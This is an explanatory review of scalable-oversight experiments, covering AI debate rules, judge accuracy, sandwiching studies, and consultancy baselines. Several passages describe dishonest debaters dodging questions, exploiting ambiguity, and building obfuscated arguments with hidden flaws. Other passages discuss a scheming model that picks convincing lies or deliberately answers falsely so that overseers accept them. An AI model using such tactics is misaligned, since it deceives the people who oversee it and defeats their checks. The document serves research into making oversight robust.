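A pilot is a small trial run before the main data collection. In debate experiments, it lets researchers see how people exploit or misunderstand the rules while the rules are still easy to change. A team that changes a rule halfway through the main experiment cannot fairly compare the sessions before and after the change. The NYU team gave judges a turn in every round only after pilots without one had gone wrong. The later coding pilots needed only 40 sessions to show that dishonest consultants were not fooling any judges.

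### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The debates that Barnes and Christiano ran at OpenAI were almost all pilots. *Writeup*, an early 2020 progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers, one honestly and one not, and a judge who found the puzzle confusing had to choose. One puzzle was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

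The team first let debaters write freely in turns of up to 350 characters and planned to show the transcripts to many Mechanical Turk workers, but the workers hurried through the task. It then switched to careful judges who could question the debaters. The debates still failed, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

The researchers therefore stopped comparing debate with baselines, which takes many sessions, and aimed instead for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. A few debates can show that judges are falling short of a target this high, because if the true rate were 90%, they would get three or more of ten debates wrong only about 7% of the time. Whenever debates failed, the team described the problem as precisely as it could, wrote a rule against it and tried again. When debates worked, the team planned to look for harder questions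 and more devious liars.

The pilots also exposed bad questions. The team dropped a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why. Other puzzles had a reasonable case for a second answer, which the researchers noticed only when they tried to write the dishonest argument. They later added a "question-definer," who answered queries about a puzzle's wording without seeing the debate. To find judges who were attentive but still needed the debaters, they required each judge to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

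### How dishonest debaters got around the rules

Under the first rules, debaters wrote free text, and dishonest debaters dodged questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side asked what that meant, then asked a question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

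The team replaced free text with a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters simultaneously made an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. The next round was about one disputed objection. The rounds continued until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

**True claims with a false implication.** A dishonest debater could now make several true claims that together suggested something false, so the honest debater had no single claim to attack. The team added a question to every round about which answer the round's claims supported better. The honest debater could then make the misleading impression the subject of the next round.

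One dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous term by arguing that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over." If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air inside it, the displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement increases, but the water does not spill. The debater used whichever meaning suited the objection, and the honest side could not explain the switch to the judge in a few words.

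The fix was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know what happened later in the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to that. If the copy says "only the ice," the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if the answers are inconsistent, the judge sees that. People cannot save copies of themselves, so the team proposed that debaters go back and replay the debate after a surprising answer, or that a teammate who has seen only the earlier part answer instead.

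If a coin toss decides whose objection the debate pursues, a dishonest debater can keep asking the same question so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can settle. The new rule made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic.

Scoring debaters by wins can reward exaggerated certainty. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. The liar looks better whenever the event happens, which is 98% of the time. The team replaced wins with a proper scoring rule. Under a logarithmic rule, the liar scores 0.03 bits more than the honest debater when the event happens and 7.6 bits less when it doesn't, which averages to about 0.12 bits less.

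An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true but not know which is false. Giving each claim a 50% chance doesn't show that they conflict. Under the last repair, each answer took the opponent's earlier answers as given, so the honest debater could say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has a 0% chance if A is true.

### The flaw nobody could locate

None of these rule changes solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* ended the series of rule changes with this problem in December 2020.

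Early on, Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She knew that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet went farther. On the honest side, she was sure this was wrong but could not say why.

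Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which, and working it out would be a step towards finding the factors. So the honest debater picks one at random to challenge, and the dishonest debater splits that range in two again. After ten splits there are 1,024 possible ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. The range still in dispute almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater's final claim is true and the dishonest debater wins.

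The liar can attack the honest side's proof in the same way, by saying it must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt this particular trick would work, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. But they could build similar arguments for every physics puzzle they were studying. Their method was to pick a subclaim that sounds relevant and is about 50% likely to be true, argue that it supports the false answer, and repeat.

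Honest arguments looked similar to the dishonest ones. The researchers partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had more than 20 steps. In one, the honest and dishonest answers to the final subquestions were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws, so some of the dishonest arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

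This severely weakened the theoretical case for debate. Cross-examination had extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose step-by-step justifications are exponentially long, but that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA, which roughly means those whose whole argument a debater could write out for checking. Debate was supposed to spare the judge from having to check the whole argument.

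*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game between two AIs. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover loses unless it can show that some probability is too high or too low. The first version had an error in its main theorem. The corrected version proves that an honest estimator can beat false arguments on average with about as much computation as the liar uses, but that an honest prover can count on winning only with an argument that survives small changes in those probabilities.

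### Ten experiments in eleven weeks

Khan and colleagues already had rules that worked reasonably well, so they instead used pilots to choose the model, prompt and speech length for the main test. They ran ten experiments with human judges between November 2023 and January 2024.

| Start | What changed | Judgments | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nov 9 | First test with people, using GPT-4 without selection of drafts | 567 | The setup worked and debate beat consultancy |
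| 2. Nov 15 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 drafts | 152 | Debate still ahead |
| 3. Nov 16 | Prompt that asks debaters to clash more | 170 | Debate still ahead |
| 4. Nov 24 | A second model criticizes each draft; debates only | 336 | Accuracy in the usual range |
| 5. Nov 30 | Short against long speeches, new prompts | 578 | Accuracy in the usual range for both lengths |
| 6. Dec 7 | Same total words for debate and consultancy | 318 | Longer transcripts did not explain debate's lead |
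| 7. Dec 12 | Judges ask questions; new consultant prompt | 241 | Debate still ahead |
| 8. Dec 20 | Main test, best of 16 drafts | 953 | 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy |
| 9. Jan 10 | No transcript at all | 480 | 60% |
| 10. Jan 12 | Weaker advocates | 519 | Debate became less accurate |

The usual range was 86% to 92% for static debates with GPT-4 models.

The team collected 6,476 judgments, of which only 953, about 15%, belong to the main test. The seven pilots took 2,362, about two and a half times as many. If all judgments took equally long, roughly $5,000 of the $35,000 in wages paid for the main test. The ten experiments total 4,314 judgments. Training and screening would account for another 1,440 if all 30 recruits finished their 48 sessions, leaving about 700 that the paper does not itemize.

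The pilots could not show which change helped, because each one used new questions and most changed several things at once. Experiments 2 and 3 each had about 80 debate judgments, so their debate accuracies could differ by ten points through chance alone. But debate kept beating consultancy under many variations, which makes it less likely that the main result depended on one lucky prompt.

The final combination was also new to the judges. Between experiment 7 and the main test, the team stopped using the critic model for debaters, gave them the best of 16 drafts instead of the best of 4, and changed the model that selected the drafts. Nothing went wrong, but a team with fewer resources would be safer running a small pilot of exactly what it plans to test.

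### Tuning with models, confirming with people

Khan and colleagues did most of their tuning with language models as judges, then checked promising advocates with people, because of the number of debates involved. To rank 20 versions of their debaters, they used a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which each player meets opponents of similar standing. Its four rounds needed 40 pairings, compared with 190 if every version had played every other. Each pairing debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides, for a total of more than 23,000 debates. At more than nine minutes per judgment, people would have needed over 3,400 hours to judge them all.

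Tests this large can detect small improvements in a prompt. Giving debaters a private scratchpad to plan their argument raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Adding a message in which the debater confirmed its assigned answer helped Claude, mainly by reducing concessions. Describing how the judge would score the debate helped Claude slightly but did not help GPT-4-Turbo.

Both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the gap was larger for the model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy, a gap of 22 points, compared with 10 points for human judges. A team that planned its human experiment around the model's result would expect an effect more than twice as large as the real one and would recruit too few people. Human and model judges also differed in three more specific ways.

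The order of the answers swayed GPT-3.5-Turbo most, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as stable as people when it had a transcript. However, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while remaining more than 98% confident, so high confidence does not rule out position bias. The team had the model judge every transcript in both orders. This doesn't work with people, because they remember the first reading when they judge the second.

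GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts where human judges were underconfident. This matters if a team wants to act only on confident verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts below 75% confidence in static debates, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. Even GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts on consultancies were often wrong. The answer form didn't accept confidence above 95%, which may explain some of the human underconfidence.

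Model judges gave the three advocates in the human experiments Elo ratings of 141 for GPT-4-Turbo, 79 for Claude 2.1 and −60 for GPT-3.5. At those ratings, Claude should have won about 69% of its debates with GPT-3.5. But in experiment 10, human judges got very similar results with Claude and GPT-3.5, and found both much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models find different things persuasive.

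This last difference also affects the main test. A model had chosen the most persuasive of 16 drafts, so both debaters had adapted to what persuades a model. A dishonest debater who had practiced on people might have fooled the human judges more often. An honest debater would have improved too, and nobody has measured which would gain more.

### Experiments without people

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind skipped the human stage. They used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the advocate and four models of varying strength as judges, on nine tasks with 128 questions each, and made about five million model calls. Collecting one human verdict per question in each of their four protocols with an advocate would have taken 4,608 sessions, nearly five times as many as in Khan and colleagues' main test.

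Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on the tasks with a hidden text, and on the others it had a small advantage or none. Testing only on QuALITY, a hidden-text task, could not have shown this difference. When advocates chose their own side, a lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, while a judge who also heard an opponent was much better at spotting a wrong answer.

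Kenton and colleagues suggested that their results with model judges may understate how well debate works, because chatbot training consists largely of answering questions and judging a debate may be unfamiliar to a model. They called for studies with human judges for comparison.

The 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which again had no human judges, show that a model judge can behave very differently from what researchers expect. To see why debate had not helped two of their pairs of models, they examined the judges' written reasoning behind correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had checked the solution itself. In one pair, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

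Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one such failure in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A program gave the right output for every positive number but the wrong one for zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks whose row for zero described a special case the program did not contain, and rejected the criticism with high confidence. The researchers could not have learned from the accuracy figures alone whether the critic had missed the bug or the judge had wrongly rejected the criticism.

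The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. For one pair, debate led consultancy by 14 points with the original prompt, which urged the judge to be skeptical, and by 7.3 with a simpler one. The skeptical prompt had made the judge reject many correct solutions in consultancy, so about half of debate's apparent benefit came from weakening the baseline.

Elasky and colleagues recommend using a small sample with known answers to test two things before relying on a model judge for a new kind of task, namely whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A gain depends on both, and testing the second requires reading transcripts.

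### What a model judge can stand in for

Model judges are good at finding faults in the advocates. Tests with them can show that a consultant concedes, that a prompt produces repetitive speeches, or that one debater is clearly stronger than the other, and can be repeated many times on the same questions. They can also rule out a task before anyone pays human judges. Elasky and colleagues tried debates about math problems and found that their models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on recent olympiad problems collected to rule out memorization. Exposing a bad step therefore told the judge little about whether the answer was right, and the team decided to look for math tasks with grades for individual steps.

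Model judges are much worse at finding the problems people have with the rules. Piloting with them would not have revealed that Mechanical Turk workers rush, that human judges misread a scoring rule as a reward for always being certain, or that non-programmers given a search engine barely use it. A few people trying the task exposed each of these problems, any of which could have ruined a main experiment.

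Choosing the right model is also hard. A model that can solve the problem alone doesn't need the debate, and one that is too weak may not check anything. A person without training in the subject may differ from both, since people can notice that a speaker has avoided a question even in a field they don't know. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that debate corrected people's judgments but not those of weaker AI models. In a case like that, a team that piloted only with models might abandon a protocol that works for people.

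## Sandwiching studies and the choice of baseline

In the main test by Khan and colleagues, human judges of debates scored 28 points higher than people with no help and ten points higher than judges of consultancies. But they scored more than four points lower than GPT-4-Turbo, the debating model, did when it read the stories and answered the questions itself.

These comparisons answer different questions. Researchers use five baselines:

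| Baseline | How it works | What a protocol shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge answers without help | The experts gave the judge useful information |
| Model alone | The researchers accept every answer the model gives | The person adds something the model lacks |
| Consultancy with an assigned answer | One expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time | The protocol is safer than questioning a single expert who may be lying |
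| Open consultancy | The model argues for the answer it thinks right, and the judge decides | The protocol improves on what people already do with a chatbot |
| Expert with full access | Someone with the source text or the training answers | Nothing more to gain: this is the ceiling, and the aim is to reach it |

When an experiment hides a text from the judge, a protocol can easily beat the judge working alone, but the model alone is harder to beat. Accepting every answer the model gives takes no effort, so a protocol that scores lower than the model alone takes people's time and makes the results worse. Such a protocol may still be worth having if it catches deliberate lies, but then researchers have to test it on lies.

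### The first sandwiching experiment

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed that safety researchers practice on models that already outperform many people at a particular task. Bowman and colleagues developed the sandwiching part of this proposal into a design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to make a model perform a task reliably. They may use any technique that doesn't involve help from experts or anything experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded, and experts check the result only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and start again. The goal is a technique that works the first time, so that people can use it where no expert can check.

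Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained only to be helpful. There were two tasks:

- **MMLU.** These are multiple-choice exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. Participants had no time limit.
- **QuALITY with a time limit.** Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The assistant had the whole story.

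The data-labeling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour. They earned no bonus for correct answers, but the researchers thought all of them made a serious effort, and each sent several pages of comments. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

The instructions encouraged participants to use the assistant creatively, for example by asking it for quotations from the story, for arguments for and against each answer, or to play one of the characters. Participants could also reset the conversation, since the assistant often defended its early mistakes. The instructions warned that anyone who simply asked the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

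| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, estimated | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant beat both people alone and the model alone. Their lead over the model alone depends on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers out of it. The lead was about 18 points on both tasks when the model was asked directly, and about ten when the model wrote out 20 lines of reasoning and a scoring model picked the best. A team that wants to claim a win over the model alone should put as much work into prompting the model as into instructing the people.

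The results cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues removed one participant from each group who did far better than the others without help, scoring 84% on MMLU in one case and 89% on QuALITY in the other. Both also beat the best model results, so there was no performance gap for the assistant to close. The researchers suspected that the two had exceptional talent for trivia and speed-reading, but could not rule out cheating. They acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the assistant does not help.

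Participants saw the right answer after every question, which would be impossible in real oversight. This probably did not teach them much, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half to the second. They also worked with the assistant first, so any practice effect would have favored the unaided condition.

Confident mistakes were a bigger problem. When the combined vote of the four assisted people reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use because people sometimes accepted plausible false claims.

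### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues credited some of the gain to skillful questioning. Participants said they asked for specific facts before asking for an answer. They also reported putting each option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question, resetting it between questions to expose inconsistencies.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that more questioning was associated with worse results on MMLU. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best on questions where they did not consult the assistant. The same pattern appeared in an unpublished repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

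Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the others. This strategy raises scores even if nobody catches the assistant's mistakes.

Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. A person knows the answers to 40 and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of those right, for a total of 55. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, they get 40 + 36 = 76. The pair beats the person alone by 21 points and the model alone by 16, which looks much like the MMLU result, even though the person accepted 24 wrong answers without noticing any of them.

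Now suppose a newer model gets 95 questions right, including all 40 that the person can answer. The pair also scores 95, because the person defers to the model on the five questions it gets wrong. If the model deliberately gave false answers to ten more of the questions the person cannot answer, the person would accept those too. The person's contribution came entirely from answering questions the model got wrong, and it disappears as models improve.

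The evidence that this happened is indirect. People ask more questions when a problem is hard, so longer conversations would tend to have more wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The explanation also does not fit QuALITY, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of turns and accuracy. People could not have known the answers to questions about a story they hadn't read, so those who worked with the assistant must have gained in some other way. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they asked for quotations and searched the story for names the assistant had mentioned. These checks relied on having a text they could search.

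### Two experiments with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that most people could not answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Each had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of them correctly. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

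In **Study 1**, 192 participants each answered four questions, one on each subject. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted freely with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave new probabilities. The guidelines included the questioning tactics from the 2022 experiment. Half of the participants also read a short argument by the model for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate. Participants spent a median of seven minutes on each question and received about £18 for the session.

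Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. This was a large gain over the judge alone, but significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. The group without the two arguments scored 69%, and the group with them scored 73%, which is not significantly different from 75%. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They helped on the questions the model had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

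In the transcripts, each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model answered incorrectly, and 72 of them got it right anyway. If overall accuracy was 71%, participants must also have got wrong roughly 100 questions that the model answered correctly, which is more than the 72 errors they corrected.

Participants reached 40 of the 72 corrections through good judgment, by getting the model to contradict itself, working out the answer from what it told them, or both. In 20 others, the model happened to support the right answer during the chat. The rest came from slips or lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that lies consistently or is wrong but coherent.

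They also offered a £6 bonus to anyone whose conversation improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on new questions by at least ten points when the model imitated it. Only half of the participants knew about the bonus in advance, and knowing made no difference to their results. Nobody earned it, although one person came within a fraction of a point.

**Study 2** gave people more time and let them check GPT-4's answers. The team hired 106 freelancers in Britain through Upwork, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and updated their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens, and gave a final probability. They could not use other AI systems. The team paid $17.50 per question.

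Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one item, participants had to pick the better of two Lojban translations of an English sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in only one word, "klaku" or "krixa." The list included instructions to look up both words, followed by less important suggestions, such as checking for idioms.

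The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74% of the time (p = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 people, those with the lists did significantly worse. In the second wave of 39 people, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and could stop researching early, there was no difference. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

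Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so the research was somewhat informative. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for what one already thinks. An AI answer usually contains some true statements, and a reader who confirms one of them may trust the conclusion too much.

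A group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Two of them were right on 90% and 88% of the questions, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so we can't conclude from it that the AI answers held good researchers back. Its scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against four to six in the main groups, as we would expect if most people in the main groups had settled on the same answers as GPT-4. The team later trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 search records from the two best researchers, but it did no better than when asked directly.

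Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and that their results are little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test a debate with several rounds, for example. Still, both studies show that a method can improve on the judge alone and still fail to beat the model alone. Comparing only "before" and "after" in Study 1 would have made the method look like a 16-point success.

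### Should the consultant be wrong half the time?

In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants worked with a model that gave its own answer and was usually right. The standard consultant instead defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The NYU team intended this setup as a worst case for training on human approval.

Critics object that real models do not behave like this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the person overseeing a deployed AI system is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The model chose that answer itself, and on most questions the answer is right.

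In the NYU data, judges of human consultants were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest and 60% when the consultant was dishonest. With a consultant who was right 75% of the time, the same judges would be right 0.75 × 88% + 0.25 × 60% = 81% of the time, six points better than someone who accepted every answer. With a consultant who was right 95% of the time, they would be right about 87% of the time, eight points worse than accepting every answer. The two would be equally accurate if the consultant was right about 83% of the time. Above 83%, these judges would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

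This calculation assumes that judges stay equally suspicious whatever the consultant's record. They probably would not, since a judge who knows the consultant is usually right will reject fewer answers, both correct and incorrect. A team can only find out by telling judges how often the consultant is right and measuring how often they reject each kind of answer.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues for a different baseline, in which the model chooses which answer to defend and its developers train it to be as convincing as possible to a non-expert. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, even a model with bad intentions will learn to choose them because they earn more reward. Roger argued that this is usually a better way to get answers from an untrusted model than assigning it a side, and is sometimes better than debate.

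In one of Roger's examples, true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is mostly noise, so the true side wins a debate only slightly more than half the time. A model that must pick a side before it knows how the judge will react still does best by picking the true side every time. In another example, the question requires a long calculation. A model that can choose its answer can do the calculation first and then defend the result, but a debater with an assigned answer gets no benefit from a calculation that contradicts it.

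One of the researchers behind the NYU experiments replied that the equal split starts both methods at 50%, so any gain comes from the method itself and small gains are easier to detect. Without the split, if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by accepting all its answers without supervising it. The judge can't do this in a debate between assigned answers. The researcher agreed that nobody would want to use consultancy with an assigned answer in practice, but thought open consultancy should be compared with "open" debate, in which the model also chooses its answer and then defends it against the next most promising one.

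Akbir Khan, the lead author of the 2024 debate study, challenged the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. A non-expert might find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and would spot the bad one only by comparing the two directly. Where lies are more convincing than the truth, a scheming model that chooses its own answer can mislead the judge every time, while a model with an assigned answer defends the truth half the time. Roger had acknowledged this case but pointed out that a judge in that position should toss a coin instead of consulting the model.

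By the end of the exchange, Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers who want to know whether debate works as intended. Roger also agreed that, with very capable AIs, open consultancy would probably do worse than debate, but thought that only experiments could show when that begins. The remaining disagreement is about what a paper may claim when debate beats assigned consultancy. That result shows that an opponent helps a judge who cannot trust the expert, but not that anyone with a good chatbot should switch to debate.

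The equal split also reduces the number of sessions needed to study cases where the model is wrong. To observe 100 of them, a team needs 200 sessions if it assigns right and wrong answers equally. If the model chooses its own answers, the team needs 400 sessions when the model is right 75% of the time and 2,000 when it is right 95% of the time. A team can address the critics and keep the equal split by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, as in the NYU calculation above, and checking whether judges behave differently when they know how often the consultant is right.

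### The missing test

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a current frontier model. Their own Study 1 came fairly close to such a test by comparing open consultancy with open consultancy plus a one-round debate. The group with the added debate scored four points higher, but the difference in improvement was not significant.

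Tests with AI judges are only slightly encouraging. Kenton and colleagues found no consistent overall advantage for open debate over open consultancy, because debate did better when the model's answer was wrong but worse when it was right. Elasky and colleagues found that debate did better than a form of open consultancy, but only for some pairs of models.

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the newest with human judges, does not settle the question either, because the researchers assigned the consultant each answer in turn. They mainly compared the results with the judges' own answers before the session.

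*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, comes closest to the missing test. It asked people recruited online to check whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual people without help were right on 75.1%. No method of helping people was likely to beat the fact-checker on the whole set.

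They therefore used the fact-checker's confidence to divide the work. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people just those sentences and accepting the fact-checker's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People then judged only the sentences that the fact-checker often got wrong, where the break-even calculation favors using human judgment.

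The team then tested nine kinds of AI help on the hard sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement. They also did significantly better than people who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score (p = 0.043) and people who saw two opposing AI reports in a kind of one-round debate (p = 0.003). People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall.

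Human judges did better here with another form of help than with the model's own answer. But the significant comparison was with a verdict and a confidence score, whereas an open consultant would also explain and defend its answer. The judges could also search the web, and the researchers had picked sentences on which the AI was unsure. If a model were confident while wrong or lying, this selection would have left its mistakes out of the set that the judges checked.

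When several people voted on each sentence with the evidence in front of them, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, significantly better than the AI alone. By a later round, the same pool of people had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than having no help. A baseline measured with beginners may therefore be too low a few months later, so teams should measure it again alongside each new test.

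## Judges with prior beliefs, and panels of judges

Judges rarely have opinions about an invented plot, which makes fiction convenient for experiments but removes a difficulty that real oversight would face. A person checking an AI's claims about a vaccine or a tax policy usually has a view already, and may accept weak arguments that agree with it and reject strong ones that don't. Recchia and colleagues found a related effect, in which people's own research made them more confident in an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

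### Measuring what the judge already believes

Researchers can sort judges into groups by surveying their general beliefs, such as whether vaccines work. Just before the session, they can also ask each judge for a verdict and a confidence level on the exact claim under debate, then ask again afterwards to see who changed their mind and in which direction.

A study needs to measure both a judge's general beliefs and their view of the specific claim, because the first doesn't reliably predict the second. For example, someone who firmly believes in masks might reject the true claim that surgical masks block viral particles better than homemade cloth ones.

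Khan and colleagues measured the starting point differently, by testing judges on questions without any transcript. That gives an average, but doesn't show which judges a debate corrected or misled. Asking each judge before and after the debate does show this, but people who have just committed to an answer may defend it. The two main studies of judges with prior beliefs both asked judges for their answers first. Neither had a comparison group that skipped this step, so the size of the effect is unknown.

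### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues looked for judges with strong views. They surveyed 650 people on Prolific about vaccines, masks and the origin of COVID-19, at a cost of about $2,000, and kept 68 after several rounds of filtering. Half held mainstream views, and the rest were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

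The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation that the researchers had collected from the web. Each session lasted three rounds and about 11 minutes, and judges could ask questions. The 68 judges completed 448 consultancies, an average of 6.6 each, and 51 of them went on to complete 448 debates, an average of 8.8 each.

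| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. Accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points higher among skeptics (p = 0.2).

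The two p-values don't show that debate's advantage is larger for mainstream judges, because a result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups differ by no more than chance would produce. Showing that would require testing whether the advantage itself differs between the groups. Rahman and colleagues ran this test and found no significant difference (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). An odds ratio of 1 would mean an equal advantage in both groups.

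Their breakdown of the consultancies shows how a single adviser can make judges less accurate. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end (40% of the mainstream judges and 61% of the skeptics). In 83 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and 75% of these judges switched to the right answer. Truthful consultants changed judges' minds more often, but because more judges started out right than wrong, about 71 lost a right answer and only 62 gained one.

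Debate prevented much of this damage. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was not clearly better at correcting judges who started out wrong. Among those who were wrong and at least 70% confident, 33% changed their answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect on confidence was similar. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.272 before debates, slightly worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after them, slightly better. In consultancy, their score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges remained overconfident after both, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

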